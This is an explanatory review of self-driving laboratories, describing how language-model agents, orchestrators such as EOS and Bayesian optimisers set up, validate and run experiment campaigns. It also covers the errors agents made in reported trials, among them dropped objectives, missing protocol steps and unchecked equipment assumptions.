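# Language-model agents and Bayesian optimisers in self-driving laboratories: how an experiment campaign is set up, handed over, supervised and checked

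## What a self-driving laboratory is and who does what in it

In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Researchers in chemistry, materials science and biology build these laboratories mostly to search for good recipes and operating conditions, such as the temperature and flow rate that give a reaction its highest yield. In the past few years, some have added an agent, which is a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that repeatedly calls software tools and reads what they return. In the newest systems, a scientist types a request, the agent prepares the equipment and submits a series of experiments, and a statistical program called a Bayesian optimiser picks the conditions for each one.

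### The cycle, and what makes it autonomous

A self-driving laboratory repeats four steps: design an experiment, make the sample, test it and analyse the result, which is used to design the next experiment. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple physical example, in which a robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbs light in the same way as a target. Designing an experiment means choosing volumes of the four liquids that add up to 250 microlitres. The robot makes the sample by pipetting the liquids into a small well in a plastic plate, then mixes them by drawing the liquid up and pushing it out again. A plate reader tests the sample by measuring how much light it absorbs at three wavelengths. Software then calculates how far those three measurements are from the target and chooses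 the next four volumes.

One round took about five minutes, and 48 rounds made up a campaign. In this report, a campaign means many runs of one protocol with different settings, aimed at a stated objective. The protocol is the ordered set of tasks in a single experiment, with some settings left open. In the dye experiment, the open settings were the volumes.

The same robot could have filled 48 wells from a list that somebody wrote the day before. That would be automation, because the machine carries out fixed steps and nothing it measures in the fifth well affects the sixth. Autonomy starts when the results of one experiment affect the choice of the next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) likewise counts a laboratory as self-driving only once experiments are selected and interpreted within a closed feedback loop. Automation and autonomy are easy to confuse because the hardware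 can be identical, and people do so often enough that *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) opens its classification with a warning about it.

Several reviewers grade autonomy in numbered levels, but their scales differ, so a level number means very little unless the scale is named. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, put most current self-driving laboratories at Level 3, where results begin to shape the next round of experiments. Fox and Martens use Level 3 for laboratories that people operate remotely and reserve Level 4 for the closed loop. They also note that a well-run Level 2 installation may be worth more to a research facility than a fragile Level 4 prototype.

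It is more useful to ask two questions from a grid that Tobias and Wahab reproduce: who sets the search space, meaning every combination of settings that the campaign is allowed to try, and who selects the experiments within it? In the closed-loop systems on that grid, a human sets the search space and a computer selects the experiments. A computer does both only at the top level, called "generative". Language-model agents blur this division somewhat. If an agent drafts the search space from a one-line prompt and the scientist approves it with little scrutiny, it is not obvious which of them set it.

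### The four parties

A campaign of the new kind involves a scientist and three pieces of software.

The scientist supplies the goal and is the only party who knows what the result is for, including which outcome counts as good, what the laboratory can afford, and much that nobody writes down. The agent has to ask about the unwritten part or guess it. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) connected an agent to a set of simulated laboratories, and guessing was its main source of errors. People also look after the equipment and samples. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test inorganic powders through the night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work and sends an alert to a graduate student, who can log in remotely and look through the cameras. On the flow-chemistry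 platform that an agent supervises in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), no reaction can begin until a technician on site has certified that the vials are in the positions recorded in the software.

The agent turns the goal into instructions that other programs can execute. This is useful because, according to Möller and colleagues, connecting an optimiser to real equipment and keeping the campaign running usually takes programming skill and statistical experience that many chemists lack. The agent works from text. It has the scientist's prompt, descriptions of the equipment, the replies to its earlier requests, and whatever chemistry it learned in training. Angelopoulos and colleagues start each conversation with an automatically assembled briefing that lists the available devices, the tasks they can perform and the parameters each task accepts. The agent cannot observe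 the bench except through these inputs, so it can detect a leaking pipette only if an instrument, a camera or a log turns the leak into something it can read. It can act only through the tools that the laboratory gives it.

The orchestrator is the software that schedules tasks on instruments and robots, checks requests and stores results. It keeps a record of which devices exist, what each can do and what each is currently doing. If a protocol refers to a missing device or sets a parameter outside its permitted range, the orchestrator returns an error. This validation doesn't check whether the experiment is worth doing, so a pointless protocol with permitted values passes. Orchestrators worked well enough without language models for years. AlabOS, the A-Lab's orchestrator, had coordinated the synthesis of more than 3,500 samples from protocols that scientists wrote in Python, according to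 Angelopoulos and colleagues. Their own agent runs on top of a different orchestrator, the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS).

The Bayesian optimiser works with less information than any other participant. It takes the limits of the search space and the settings and numerical results of the experiments so far, and returns the settings for the next experiment. To choose them, it fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and uses both to score the candidates. Qin and colleagues' optimiser handled three dye volumes, with water making up the rest, and three absorbance readings. It had no representation of colour or liquid. An optimiser can use a little chemical information if somebody encodes the molecules as numerical descriptors, which Möller and colleagues' software allows. But a faulty measurement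 goes into the model like any other number unless another participant catches it.

A self-driving laboratory lets a program choose the next experiment, even when the program has little information, because there can be far too many candidates to test them all. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020), a robot varied ten ingredients and conditions in search of a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water. That gave more than 98 million candidate experiments, according to the University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?*. The robot ran 688 of them in eight days, or roughly one in 140,000, and a Bayesian search algorithm led it to mixtures six times as active as the ones it started from.

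Real systems do not always keep the four parties separate. Möller and colleagues split the agent in two, with a coordinating model that interprets the goal and a specialist that writes the campaign as an ordinary Python program. That program runs the repetitive loop, the optimiser runs as a separate service, and each platform's own interface does the checking that a full orchestrator would do in other systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, favour the same general division, in which the language model proposes plans and structured tools verify and execute them. They argue that an unchecked suggestion from a language model is hard to trust and reproduce, and may break a safety limit without anyone noticing.

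### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model produces text, so another program has to carry out the actions it requests. This program gives the model a list of tools. When the model writes a request in the right form, known as a tool call, the program executes it and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. A tool call might be "submit campaign" with a protocol and a number of experiments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools in this way, which lets a laboratory describe its functions once and open them to any compatible agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, each tool has a unique name and a schema that states what inputs it takes. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and a year later its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced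 the standard's transfer to a fund under the Linux Foundation. The EOS agent reaches its orchestrator through more than 40 MCP tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but each laboratory's software has to provide for that. EOS runs calls that only read information at once, but it holds any call that would alter equipment, records or a campaign until the user approves it.

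### One campaign from prompt to result

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the following campaign in a virtual laboratory, where a fluid simulation replaced the dyes. The aim was to mix cyan, magenta, yellow and black into a target colour close to black. The agent had drafted the protocol in response to an earlier prompt.

1. The scientist asks the agent to load the colour laboratory and the mixing protocol, then to submit a campaign of 30 experiments, one at a time, with the target colour.
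2. The agent calls a tool that loads the laboratory: a robot arm, three stations that dispense and detect colour, and a station that cleans containers.
3. With another call the agent registers the protocol. The order of the tasks is now fixed, and ten settings remain open: the volume and strength of each of the four colours, the mixing time and the mixing speed.
4. The agent submits the campaign. It takes no further part in choosing experiments.
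5. The optimiser proposes ten values, the orchestrator runs the protocol with them, and the distance between the resulting colour and the target goes back to the optimiser. The loop continues until all 30 experiments are done.
6. The scientist asks for the best result, and the agent queries the orchestrator's database and reports it.

The campaign reached the colour [1,1,1] against a target of [2,2,2], on a scale that runs to 255. According to the agent's own summary, the campaign had found near-optimal settings by experiment 16, six experiments after the Bayesian phase began. This is decent evidence that the handover from prompt to optimiser works, but it provides none about spills, blocked nozzles or drifting sensors, which the virtual laboratory was not meant to test.

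### Who picks the next experiment

An agent can do all the preparation without helping to choose the next experiment, so it helps to classify campaigns by who or what makes that choice.

In an optimiser-led campaign, such as the one above, the Bayesian optimiser picks each experiment after the initial design, which is the first few experiments that give the surrogate model its starting data. In an agent-led campaign, the language model reads the results so far and chooses the next settings, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did in three of the six campaigns that Qin and colleagues ran. In a mixed campaign, both contribute to the choice. In the system of Möller and colleagues, for example, the optimiser supplies the candidates in the routine loop, and the agent can propose its own experiments when it judges that the campaign needs them.

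The line between agent-led and optimiser-led campaigns is not sharp. Qin and colleagues gave their agent a Python environment that included BoTorch, the library they had used to build the competing Bayesian optimiser. The agent could write its own optimiser and use its suggestions. Such a campaign would still count as agent-led, because the model would make the final decision.

### History

Closed-loop experiments are older than the name "self-driving laboratory". Tobias and Wahab trace them to a 1982 system that adjusted its own solvents to separate organic compounds, and to a 1988 system in which a robot arm and a spectrophotometer raised reaction yields by changing the reaction time or the amount of one reagent. The Robot Scientist project also automated the generation of hypotheses. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues,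 2004) described a system that proposed explanations of what yeast genes do, chose and ran growth experiments to rule some of them out, and repeated the cycle. Its way of choosing experiments cost about a third as much as always taking the cheapest one and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, though the task was to reconstruct parts of a pathway that the team had already modelled. *The Automation of Science* (2009) reported new findings from the group's robot Adam, which generated and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. The researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand. King traces the modern self-driving laboratory to Adam's successor, the drug-screening robot Eve of 2015, but his team built both robots, and the 1988 system already used results to set the next conditions.

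Around 2020 Bayesian optimisation became a common way to steer such loops. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems from that year, among them Ada for solar-cell materials, BEAR for 3D-printed structures and the mobile robot at Liverpool. Language models entered with Coscientist, which *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes. It was built around GPT-4 and four commands: search the web, run Python, look up documentation and run an experiment. Coscientist planned two well-known coupling reactions and wrote the code that ran them on a liquid-handling robot, while people moved the plates by hand. In its optimisation test, the model looked up each yield in a table of reactions that other groups had already measured, instead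 of running new ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers connected language models to full orchestrators. IvoryOS (2025) could turn a sentence into a protocol but, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, kept no conversation history and did not return validation errors to the model. Their EOS agent does both and also submits and monitors campaigns, so far in simulated laboratories. Möller and colleagues used an agent on two physical platforms. On one, it supervised a five-day flow-chemistry campaign of 23 experiments, during which the yield rose from 30% to 59%.

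## Loading the equipment and registering a protocol

Before a campaign can start, the orchestrator needs a description of the equipment and a protocol that uses it. In the colour-mixing campaign, the tool calls that loaded them only activated existing files, a laboratory description written by people and a protocol drafted by the agent. Most of the errors that can occur at this stage are in those files.

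### What the agent reads before it writes

EOS describes a laboratory at three levels. The laboratory definition lists the devices, and a device specification gives the details of each one. A task specification covers a single operation, such as mixing colours, and lists the devices it needs, the settings it takes, and the units and permitted range of each setting. These descriptions go into the agent's briefing, along with an explanation of EOS's vocabulary. Part of the briefing depends on what the scientist has on screen. On a campaign's progress page, for instance, it includes the campaign's name, so the scientist doesn't have to give it. Sending every specification each time costs money, so Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting with names and short descriptions and letting the agent fetch the full specifications it needs.

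The agent needs the current definitions because orchestrators change. UNC Robotics, which develops EOS, called a protocol an "experiment" in an older manual page, *Experiments*, where the colour-mixing example had ten tasks. Its current page, *Protocols*, has seven tasks for the same job and different names for several fields. A language model working from memory of the older page could easily write a file that no longer loads.

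### The protocol as a graph of tasks

An EOS protocol is a text file in YAML, a format for structured lists that both people and programs can read. It describes a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from one task to another that can't start until the first has finished. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to where it started. If one did, a task would have to finish before it could start, and the experiment would never run.

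In the colour-mixing example, a robot arm fetches a beaker and takes it to a colour station. The station mixes the colours in the beaker and measures the result as red, green and blue values. A scoring task then calculates how far those values are from the target. The remaining three tasks empty the beaker, clean it and put it back in storage. Emptying has to wait for the measurement but not for the score, so the arm can start clearing up while the software is still calculating.

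A protocol can specify a setting in three ways. It can give a fixed value, such as the place where the beaker goes at the end. It can also refer to an earlier task. The virtual laboratory has three colour stations, and the orchestrator picks whichever is free when the beaker arrives. The mixing task therefore refers to the station that the first task used, because otherwise the colours might go to a station with no beaker in it. Finally, the protocol can mark a setting "eos_dynamic", which means that an optimiser or a person must supply a value before a run can start.

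The optimiser chooses values for the ten open settings of the mixing task. The documented file has an eleventh open setting, the target colour in the scoring task, which the scientist must set because an optimiser could otherwise match the target by changing it. The file marks all eleven with the same word, and a second file, written in Python, determines which of them the optimiser controls and within what limits.

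A protocol can also contain conditions, such as repeating the colour measurement only if the score is worse than 0.2. EOS permits comparisons combined with "and", "or" and "not", but no arithmetic, and a condition can refer only to tasks that come earlier in the graph. EOS checks these expressions when it loads the file, before any equipment moves.

### Validation and correction

The agent first looks up any information it still lacks, such as an existing protocol or a device specification. It then writes the YAML file and calls a validation tool, which sends the file to the orchestrator. The orchestrator checks for missing devices, out-of-range values, units that don't match the task specification, and circular dependencies.

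EOS returns all the errors it finds in a single message. If it stopped at the first error, a file with six mistakes could take six rounds to repair, with the agent rereading its context each time. The agent edits and resubmits the file until no errors remain or it reaches a step limit.

EOS then draws the protocol as a diagram that the scientist can inspect and edit. The diagram and the YAML file use the same stored data, so if the scientist moves an arrow, the agent's YAML file changes too. When neither the scientist nor the agent has further changes to make, the agent can load the laboratory and register the protocol, subject to the user's approval.

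### The trials of May 2026

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent only in simulated laboratories. Besides the virtual colour laboratory, they used copies of two real chemistry platforms. For these, they gave the agent only the platforms' definition files and tested whether it could write a correct protocol.

The main prompt was for a campaign to match a target colour by varying the colour volumes and intensities, the mixing time and the mixing speed. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 33 of 35 attempts right without manual edits or follow-up prompts. On average, an attempt took 184 seconds and cost 50 cents. The researchers then tried three more prompts ten times each: mix cyan and magenta to make purple, make two mixtures in parallel and compare them, and mix colours in two stages. The agent got all 30 right, bringing its total to 63 of 65, or 97%.

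The 94% success rate on the main prompt is the better guide to campaigns, because the other three prompts did not ask for an optimiser. It is a loose estimate because it comes from only 35 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 98%. The trials also barely tested the correction loop. On the main prompt, the agent made an average of 0.1 corrections per attempt and never more than one, so its success came mostly from good first drafts. A 15-task crystallisation protocol tested the loop a little more, with an average of one correction over five attempts.

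Another test checked whether the agent could ignore irrelevant equipment. The researchers described a laboratory for separating compounds between two liquids, added devices that the job did not need, including a centrifuge, a hot plate and a pH meter, and asked the agent to weigh one vial. It chose the right devices and ignored the rest in all ten attempts, which cost about 20 cents each. This is encouraging for laboratories with a lot of equipment, though ten successes out of ten would also be consistent with a true success rate of 75%.

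The researchers also calculated how many clicks and keystrokes the agent saves. Specifying the crystallisation protocol by hand in the visual editor takes about 3,800, compared with 140 through the agent. Weighing the vial takes about 750 by hand and 84 through the agent. These counts are minimums for a user who never makes a mistake, and the researchers did not time real scientists. The counts also exclude checking the agent's work. Somebody still has to read through a 15-task protocol that they didn't write, which may take longer than typing the request.

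### Valid protocols that are wrong

Validation caught neither of the two failures on the main prompt. In one, the agent left an import statement out of the optimiser's Python file. The program would have crashed without the library which that statement loads. EOS missed the error because it validates only the YAML. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose also parsing and compiling the Python, but that alone probably wouldn't have caught this error, because a Python file with a missing import still compiles and fails only when the program reaches the undefined name. The check would have to run the file or scan it for undefined names.

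In the other failure, the protocol mixed the colours without fetching a beaker first. Its tasks could all have been valid, with permitted settings, and a validator can't catch a missing task unless somebody has written down that it is required. The omission is harmless in a simulation, but a real station might have poured its dyes onto an empty platform.

The balance in the extraction laboratory is a less obvious case. The agent assumed that the balance did not need zeroing, and Angelopoulos and colleagues list this among its errors even though they scored all ten weighing protocols as correct. If the assumption were false on a real bench, the run would finish normally and return a believable weight that was off by a constant amount, and an optimiser could not detect the error.

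A protocol can be complete and correct and still be for the wrong experiment. If a scientist asks for a solubility screen and the agent writes a correct protocol for a calibration run, no error message will appear.

The main remedy in EOS is a tool that lets the agent ask the scientist up to ten questions, each with several suggested answers and a box for a different one. When the researchers tried it on the crystallisation campaign, the agent noticed that the prompt gave no objectives and asked for them. In several attempts it also pointed out that the calibration phase was slow and asked whether to separate it so that it wouldn't repeat in every run.

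This works only for gaps that the agent recognises, because the agent decides when to ask. If it assumes that a balance is zeroed, it won't ask about it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest generating several candidate protocols for the same prompt and looking at where they differ. If only half the drafts zero the balance, the difference reveals the assumption even if the agent didn't notice it. They have not tested this, and it would miss any assumption that all the drafts share.

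### What other systems check before a run

EOS compares one set of files with another, while *AutoLabs*, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that prepares experiments for a liquid-handling robot, also has a language model reread the procedure. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes two modes for this reviewing agent. In "guided" mode, it checks for listed common mistakes, such as using the wrong array of vials. In "unguided" mode, it reads the whole procedure and the conversation behind it, looks for any error, and can revise up to five times. Ordinary code then translates the finished steps into the robot's file format, because the developers found that fixed rules did this without error.

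A reviewer of this kind can look for mistakes of meaning, such as treating a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as the pure substance. The weaker models in one benchmark did this, which made the calculated amounts wrong although the steps looked reasonable. Across five benchmark experiments, guided checks mostly improved the list of steps, while unguided checks improved the chemical amounts, cutting the error by 37% in one configuration and by more than half in the others. Some of the improvement in amounts probably came from the model used for reviewing, since unguided checks always used a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), even when the agents that wrote the procedure did not. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and the scores compare the procedures with ones that people wrote, not with results from the robot.

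*UniLabOS* (2025) describes an operating system for laboratories that checks much more of the physical set-up. The system keeps one map of which containers belong where and another of which places a tube or robot arm can connect. Before moving a liquid, it checks that a route exists and that no other task has reserved the equipment. It can also track volumes and simulate the robot's movements to look for collisions. It records the transfer only after the devices and any available sensor or camera confirm it. If the confirmation doesn't come, it restores the previous record and reports an error. The developers ran UniLabOS on four physical set-ups, one of which made 5.3 grams of a compound in a two-step synthesis. They leave for future work the question of how often an agent's plans fail.

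Even within one system, "validated" can mean different things for different instruments. *LabCompiler* (2026) gives each of 45 devices an explicit description of what it can do, and the software checks requested actions against the limits of the device and its supplies. Some devices have a manufacturer's simulator or an offline one. Others have only a contract check, which compares the request with the device's declared interface. In a more ambitious version of this idea, agents would write whole experiments as declarative configurations, which state what should happen. Other software would then analyse them for safety, assign the equipment and schedule the work.

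### When the equipment differs from its description

All of these checks depend on a correct description of the equipment. The flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues came close to an error of this kind. The operator's table and the platform's live description of its own capabilities both gave the light intensity as 0 to 100%, but the lamp mounted on the reactor could only be set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The agent found these five values in a separate, more specific description of the lamp and limited the search space to them.

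Two sources agreed here, but both were too general. If the agent had stopped there, the optimiser could have proposed a light level of 60%, which the lamp does not support. If the lamp rejected the request, one run would fail. Silently rounding to the nearest setting would do more harm, because the optimiser would then learn from a light level that the reaction never received.

The contents of a laboratory bench change with every step, so an accurate description may be wrong a few hours later. Google built a framework called VERID to deal with this. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe it as a digital twin, a software model of the bench that the system keeps up to date as the robot works. The twin records where each plate and lid is, how many pipette tips remain, and what each well contains, including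 the height of the liquid. An agent can query it before writing anything.

The agent submits its work in blocks, such as a single dilution series. VERID copies the current state of the twin and runs the block on the copy, skipping the waiting times. It rejects blocks that would pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw air from an empty well, overfill a container or run out of tips. It checks each block again immediately before sending it to the robot, in case something has changed.

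*Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, Google Research's October 2026 announcement, presents this work as part of an effort to design proteins that bind to cancer targets. The published tests of VERID itself used only food colouring and water. 张 (2026), in the newspaper report *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* on the announcement, relays Google's description of the system as a research prototype, in which scientists still review the plans and supervise the robots.

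In the simulated run for one of the dye tests, an agent running on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips and taking samples in two groups of four, which the simulator accepted.

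The results were still wrong, with the eighth channel appearing to deliver between 28% and 47% less dye than the others. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a diagnostic experiment that left the first tip out of the mixing instead of the eighth, and the shortfall moved to the first channel. The eighth channel had been working properly. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which then washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended amount. The simulator had prevented a collision but passed a replacement that spoiled the data, because it tracks volumes and positions but does not model a film of liquid inside a tip.

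In another test, a series of dilutions that should have halved the concentration each time reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching video from the side of the plate found that the tips were at the bottom of the wells, where they picked up a dense layer of dye, and that some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing through the full depth of the liquid brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. The original height of zero was the software's default, so it had passed every check.

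Developers are now trying to have agents improve the descriptions as well as read them. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), an agent assembles a digital twin from photographs of the laboratory and the model numbers of its equipment, and feedback from the physical devices then helps to calibrate it. Delley and colleagues gave agents the task of working out the composition of unknown dye mixtures. The agents wrote down what they learned about their equipment, such as the smallest volume the pipette could transfer reliably and the point at which the camera saturated, and these notes were passed to the agent in the next run. With the notes, the average error score fell from 307 to 58 when agents could look at intermediate results, but rose slightly, from 142 to 162, when they had to commit to the whole experiment in advance. Each condition was run only once, so the difference may be partly luck,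 but notes about equipment plausibly help most when the agent can still act on what it measures.

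## Writing the campaign specification

A registered protocol leaves some settings open, such as the colour volumes, and the campaign specification determines how the optimiser will choose them. It consists of the objective, the search space, any constraints, the budget and the optimiser's own settings. Software can supply defaults for some of these. BayBE, the optimisation library that Möller and colleagues' system uses by default, requires only an objective and a search space, according to *Campaigns* in its user guide. Agents have made their most serious specification errors in those two parts, probably because both depend on what the scientist wants, which prompts often leave out.

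### The EOS optimiser file

The *Campaigns* page of the EOS orchestrator's manual shows the optimiser file for the colour-mixing example. The file is a short Python program that sits next to the protocol. It imports components from an optimisation library and defines one function, which returns the options below and the type of optimiser that should use them.

| Entry in the file | Value | Effect |
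|---|---|---|
| Inputs: four colour volumes | 0 to 25 each | How much cyan, magenta, yellow and black to dispense |
| Inputs: four colour strengths | 2 to 100 each | How concentrated each colour is |
| Input: mixing time | 1 to 45 | How long to mix |
| Input: mixing speed | 100 to 200 | How fast to mix |
| Output | Loss from the scoring task, minimise, weight 1.0 | Makes the distance from the target colour as small as possible |
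| Constraints | None | No rule links one setting to another |
| Acquisition function | qUCB, beta = 1 | Ranks the untried recipes |
| Initial samples | 10 | Experiments before the surrogate model starts choosing |
| Initial sampling method | Sobol | Spreads those experiments evenly over the search space |

Each input line has a name, a lower limit and an upper limit. The name joins a task to one of its settings, as in "mix_colors.cyan_volume", and must match the protocol exactly, because EOS uses it to send the optimiser's value to the right task. The units are in the task specification, so a person who reads only this file can't tell whether a limit of 25 means millilitres or microlitres. The word "ContinuousInput" on each line allows any value between the limits, including fractions.

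The last line names the built-in Bayesian optimiser. A laboratory can substitute its own program there, and *Optimizers*, another page of the EOS manual, includes one that picks every recipe at random. Running that program on the same search space would show how much better the Bayesian optimiser does than random selection.

The file doesn't contain the target colour, the number of experiments or the number to run at once. The scientist gave those in the prompt, and the agent passed them on when it submitted the campaign. Anyone checking the whole specification therefore has to read the protocol, the optimiser file and the submission.

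### Objectives

Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, argue that defining the objective can matter more than choosing the algorithm, since the optimiser can improve only the number it receives. That number may be a measurement to maximise, such as conductivity, or one to minimise. If the scientist wants a particular value, the usual score is the distance from it:

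score = −|measured value − target value|

When a result is scored by its negative distance from a target, the best possible score is zero. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't include that limit and gives some probability to scores above zero, so it may predict impossible improvements near the target. Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest cutting off the part of the prediction above zero.

It is easy to get the sign of the objective wrong. *Running optimizations*, a GEECS-Plugins guide for people who operate beam experiments, shows a campaign that looks for the brightest camera signal. The scoring program returns the negative of the brightness, so the specification correctly tells the optimiser to minimise the score. If somebody changed "minimise" to "maximise" because the goal was a bright signal, the optimiser would look for the dimmest signal instead.

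When a campaign has several objectives, such as yield and purity, the scientist can combine them into one weighted score or keep them separate. A weighted score gives a single best result, but before seeing any results, someone has to decide how much yield to give up for a gain in purity. Keeping the objectives separate produces a Pareto front, the set of results that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The scientist can then choose from real results, though mapping the whole front usually takes more experiments than finding one good point.

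### Variables, bounds and constraints

Every open setting adds a dimension to the search space, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend including only variables likely to affect the objective. *In-Situ Inverse Design of a Plasma Metamaterial Beam Steering Device* (2026) reports a physical experiment with 91 variables, one for each plasma discharge. The optimiser kept jumping to very different configurations and back again, so progress was noisy, and slow warm-ups limited the number of trials. Computing time also grows with the number of variables. Pratiush, Houston and colleagues (*Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope*, 2026) tuned a microscope whose hardware needed about four seconds per step. The optimiser's calculations took about as long with three variables, but peaked at more than 100 seconds with seven.

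The colour-mixing file probably has more variables than it needs. A large volume of weak cyan and a small volume of strong cyan can add similar amounts of pigment, so the search space contains many near-duplicates. A colour's strength also has no effect when its volume is 0. Yet after the 30-experiment campaign, the EOS agent reported that the five best recipes all had a yellow volume of 0 and a yellow strength of 100, and it called both settings critical. An optimiser can leave an irrelevant setting at one value, and recognising that the setting is irrelevant takes some knowledge of the process.

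Setting the limits too wide wastes experiments, and setting them too narrow excludes good recipes without the results showing what was missed. The choice is largely a matter of judgement. One of the two EOS pages allows mixing speeds from 100 to 200, and the other from 10 to 500. If the best result is at the edge of the range and that limit is an arbitrary number, a better recipe may lie just beyond it. The best result in the colour campaign was also at an edge, but this was harmless because the limit was zero yellow and nobody can dispense less than that.

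Someone also has to decide whether each setting is continuous or stepped. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their agent made this choice arbitrarily for the mixing settings. Treating a stepped setting as continuous leads to requests the equipment can't carry out, such as the 60% light level in the flow-chemistry example. The opposite mistake may leave the best value between two steps.

Constraints express rules that limits on single settings can't. If the file has none, the optimiser may propose a recipe with 25 units of every colour, or one with no colour at all. The simulation can handle either, but the first would overflow a real beaker that holds less than 100 units. A constraint on the total volume prevents this.

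Wakabayashi and Otsuka separate hard constraints, which exclude part of the search space, from soft ones, which make it less attractive. A setting that would damage the instrument needs a hard constraint, but a belief about where the best recipe lies should usually be a soft one because it may be wrong. In one project they describe, researchers growing lanthanum aluminate films expected the best ones to contain equal amounts of lanthanum and aluminium, so they lowered the scores of other mixtures but did not forbid them. The search reached a good film within 15 growth runs, compared with 43 without this guidance. The best film was slightly outside the expected range, so a hard constraint would have excluded it.

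### Initial design and the budget arithmetic

The Sobol method spreads the initial experiments evenly, without using any knowledge of the chemistry. An agent can instead choose them deliberately. In the flow-chemistry campaign of Möller and colleagues, the agent picked six that together included all five photocatalysts and both oxidants. Six evenly spread experiments might have missed a catalyst, but a deliberate choice also reflects any biases the agent has about the chemistry.

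Too few initial experiments can give the model a misleading start. Ten is already a thin sample for ten variables, since a search space with ten dimensions has 1,024 corners. Too many use up the budget, and the calculation is simple:

experiments chosen by the model = total experiments − initial experiments

In a campaign of 30 experiments with 10 initial samples, the model chooses the remaining 20. The optimiser file on the other EOS page has only six variables but specifies 50 initial samples. If somebody copied that number into a 30-experiment campaign, the model would not choose any of the experiments. The campaign would need 70 experiments for the model to choose 20.

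This mistake could easily go unnoticed. The campaign would still have a best result, and a chart of the best result so far would still show improvement, because the best of 30 scattered recipes usually beats the best of five. The number of initial samples is in the optimiser file and the total is in the submission, so neither number looks wrong where it appears. An orchestrator could compare the two before starting and warn the scientist, and this check would be easy to add.

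### How to choose, how many at once and when to stop

The acquisition function affects how readily the campaign tries uncertain recipes. GEECS-Plugins recommends expected improvement for a single smooth objective and the upper confidence bound, which the EOS file uses, for noisy measurements. In the upper confidence bound, beta sets how much weight uncertainty gets. If beta is too low, the campaign may settle near its first decent result, and if it is too high, the campaign maps the search space thoroughly without improving much.

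Running several experiments at once saves time but gives the model fewer chances to learn. If each experiment takes an hour, 20 experiments take 20 hours one at a time and four hours in groups of five. The model gets new data after every experiment in the first case, but only after every group in the second. BayBE's guide therefore advises running experiments one after another if the budget is fixed and time allows. It also advises against requesting ten recipes and running the three that look best. The optimiser chooses the recipes in a group together, and a larger group can include more risky recipes because only one has to succeed.

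The total number of experiments is the simplest stopping rule, and it makes the cost predictable. But it can waste experiments. In the colour campaign, the last ten didn't improve the result. Stopping after a run of experiments without improvement would have saved some of them, but it can also end a campaign that is about to find something better. GEECS-Plugins runs its loop until the operator stops it.

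A campaign can also stop when it reaches a target, but the stopping rule has to allow for measurement error. Möller and colleagues' agent ran a physical campaign to find a liquid whose droplets met a surface at 65°, and any single reading within one degree of that would have ended it. When the platform measured one mixture on three occasions, it returned 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°. That spread is slightly wider than the two-degree target window, so one reading could by chance have stopped the campaign at a liquid that didn't meet the goal. This never happened, because no reading fell in the window. Requiring a second reading before stopping would guard against such an error, but it would take one more experiment.

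### Specifications that agents got wrong

PurPOSE is a robotic platform at the University of British Columbia that purifies pharmaceutical compounds by crystallising them. Its developers vary the temperature difference, the cooling rate and the final temperature to optimise crystal yield, purity and the rejection of impurities. Angelopoulos and colleagues asked their agent for a crystallisation campaign in a simulated copy of this laboratory. Their prompt named the three phases of the work but no objectives. The agent's first attempt optimised only yield and made the shaking speed a variable, although PurPOSE's developers keep it constant.

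Dropping the other two objectives is the more serious error. Cooling a solution further generally brings out more of the compound, but it can also bring out impurities, and crystals that grow quickly may trap them. An optimiser that receives only the yield cannot take these impurities into account. Including the shaking speed is more debatable, because it might affect the crystals but adds a fourth dimension to a search that the developers ran in three.

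Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the open-ended prompt rather than the agent. This is partly fair, because the agent had only the definition files and couldn't look up the developers' goals. But scientists will write prompts like this one, and the agent could have asked for clarification, as it did in the trials of the question-asking tool.

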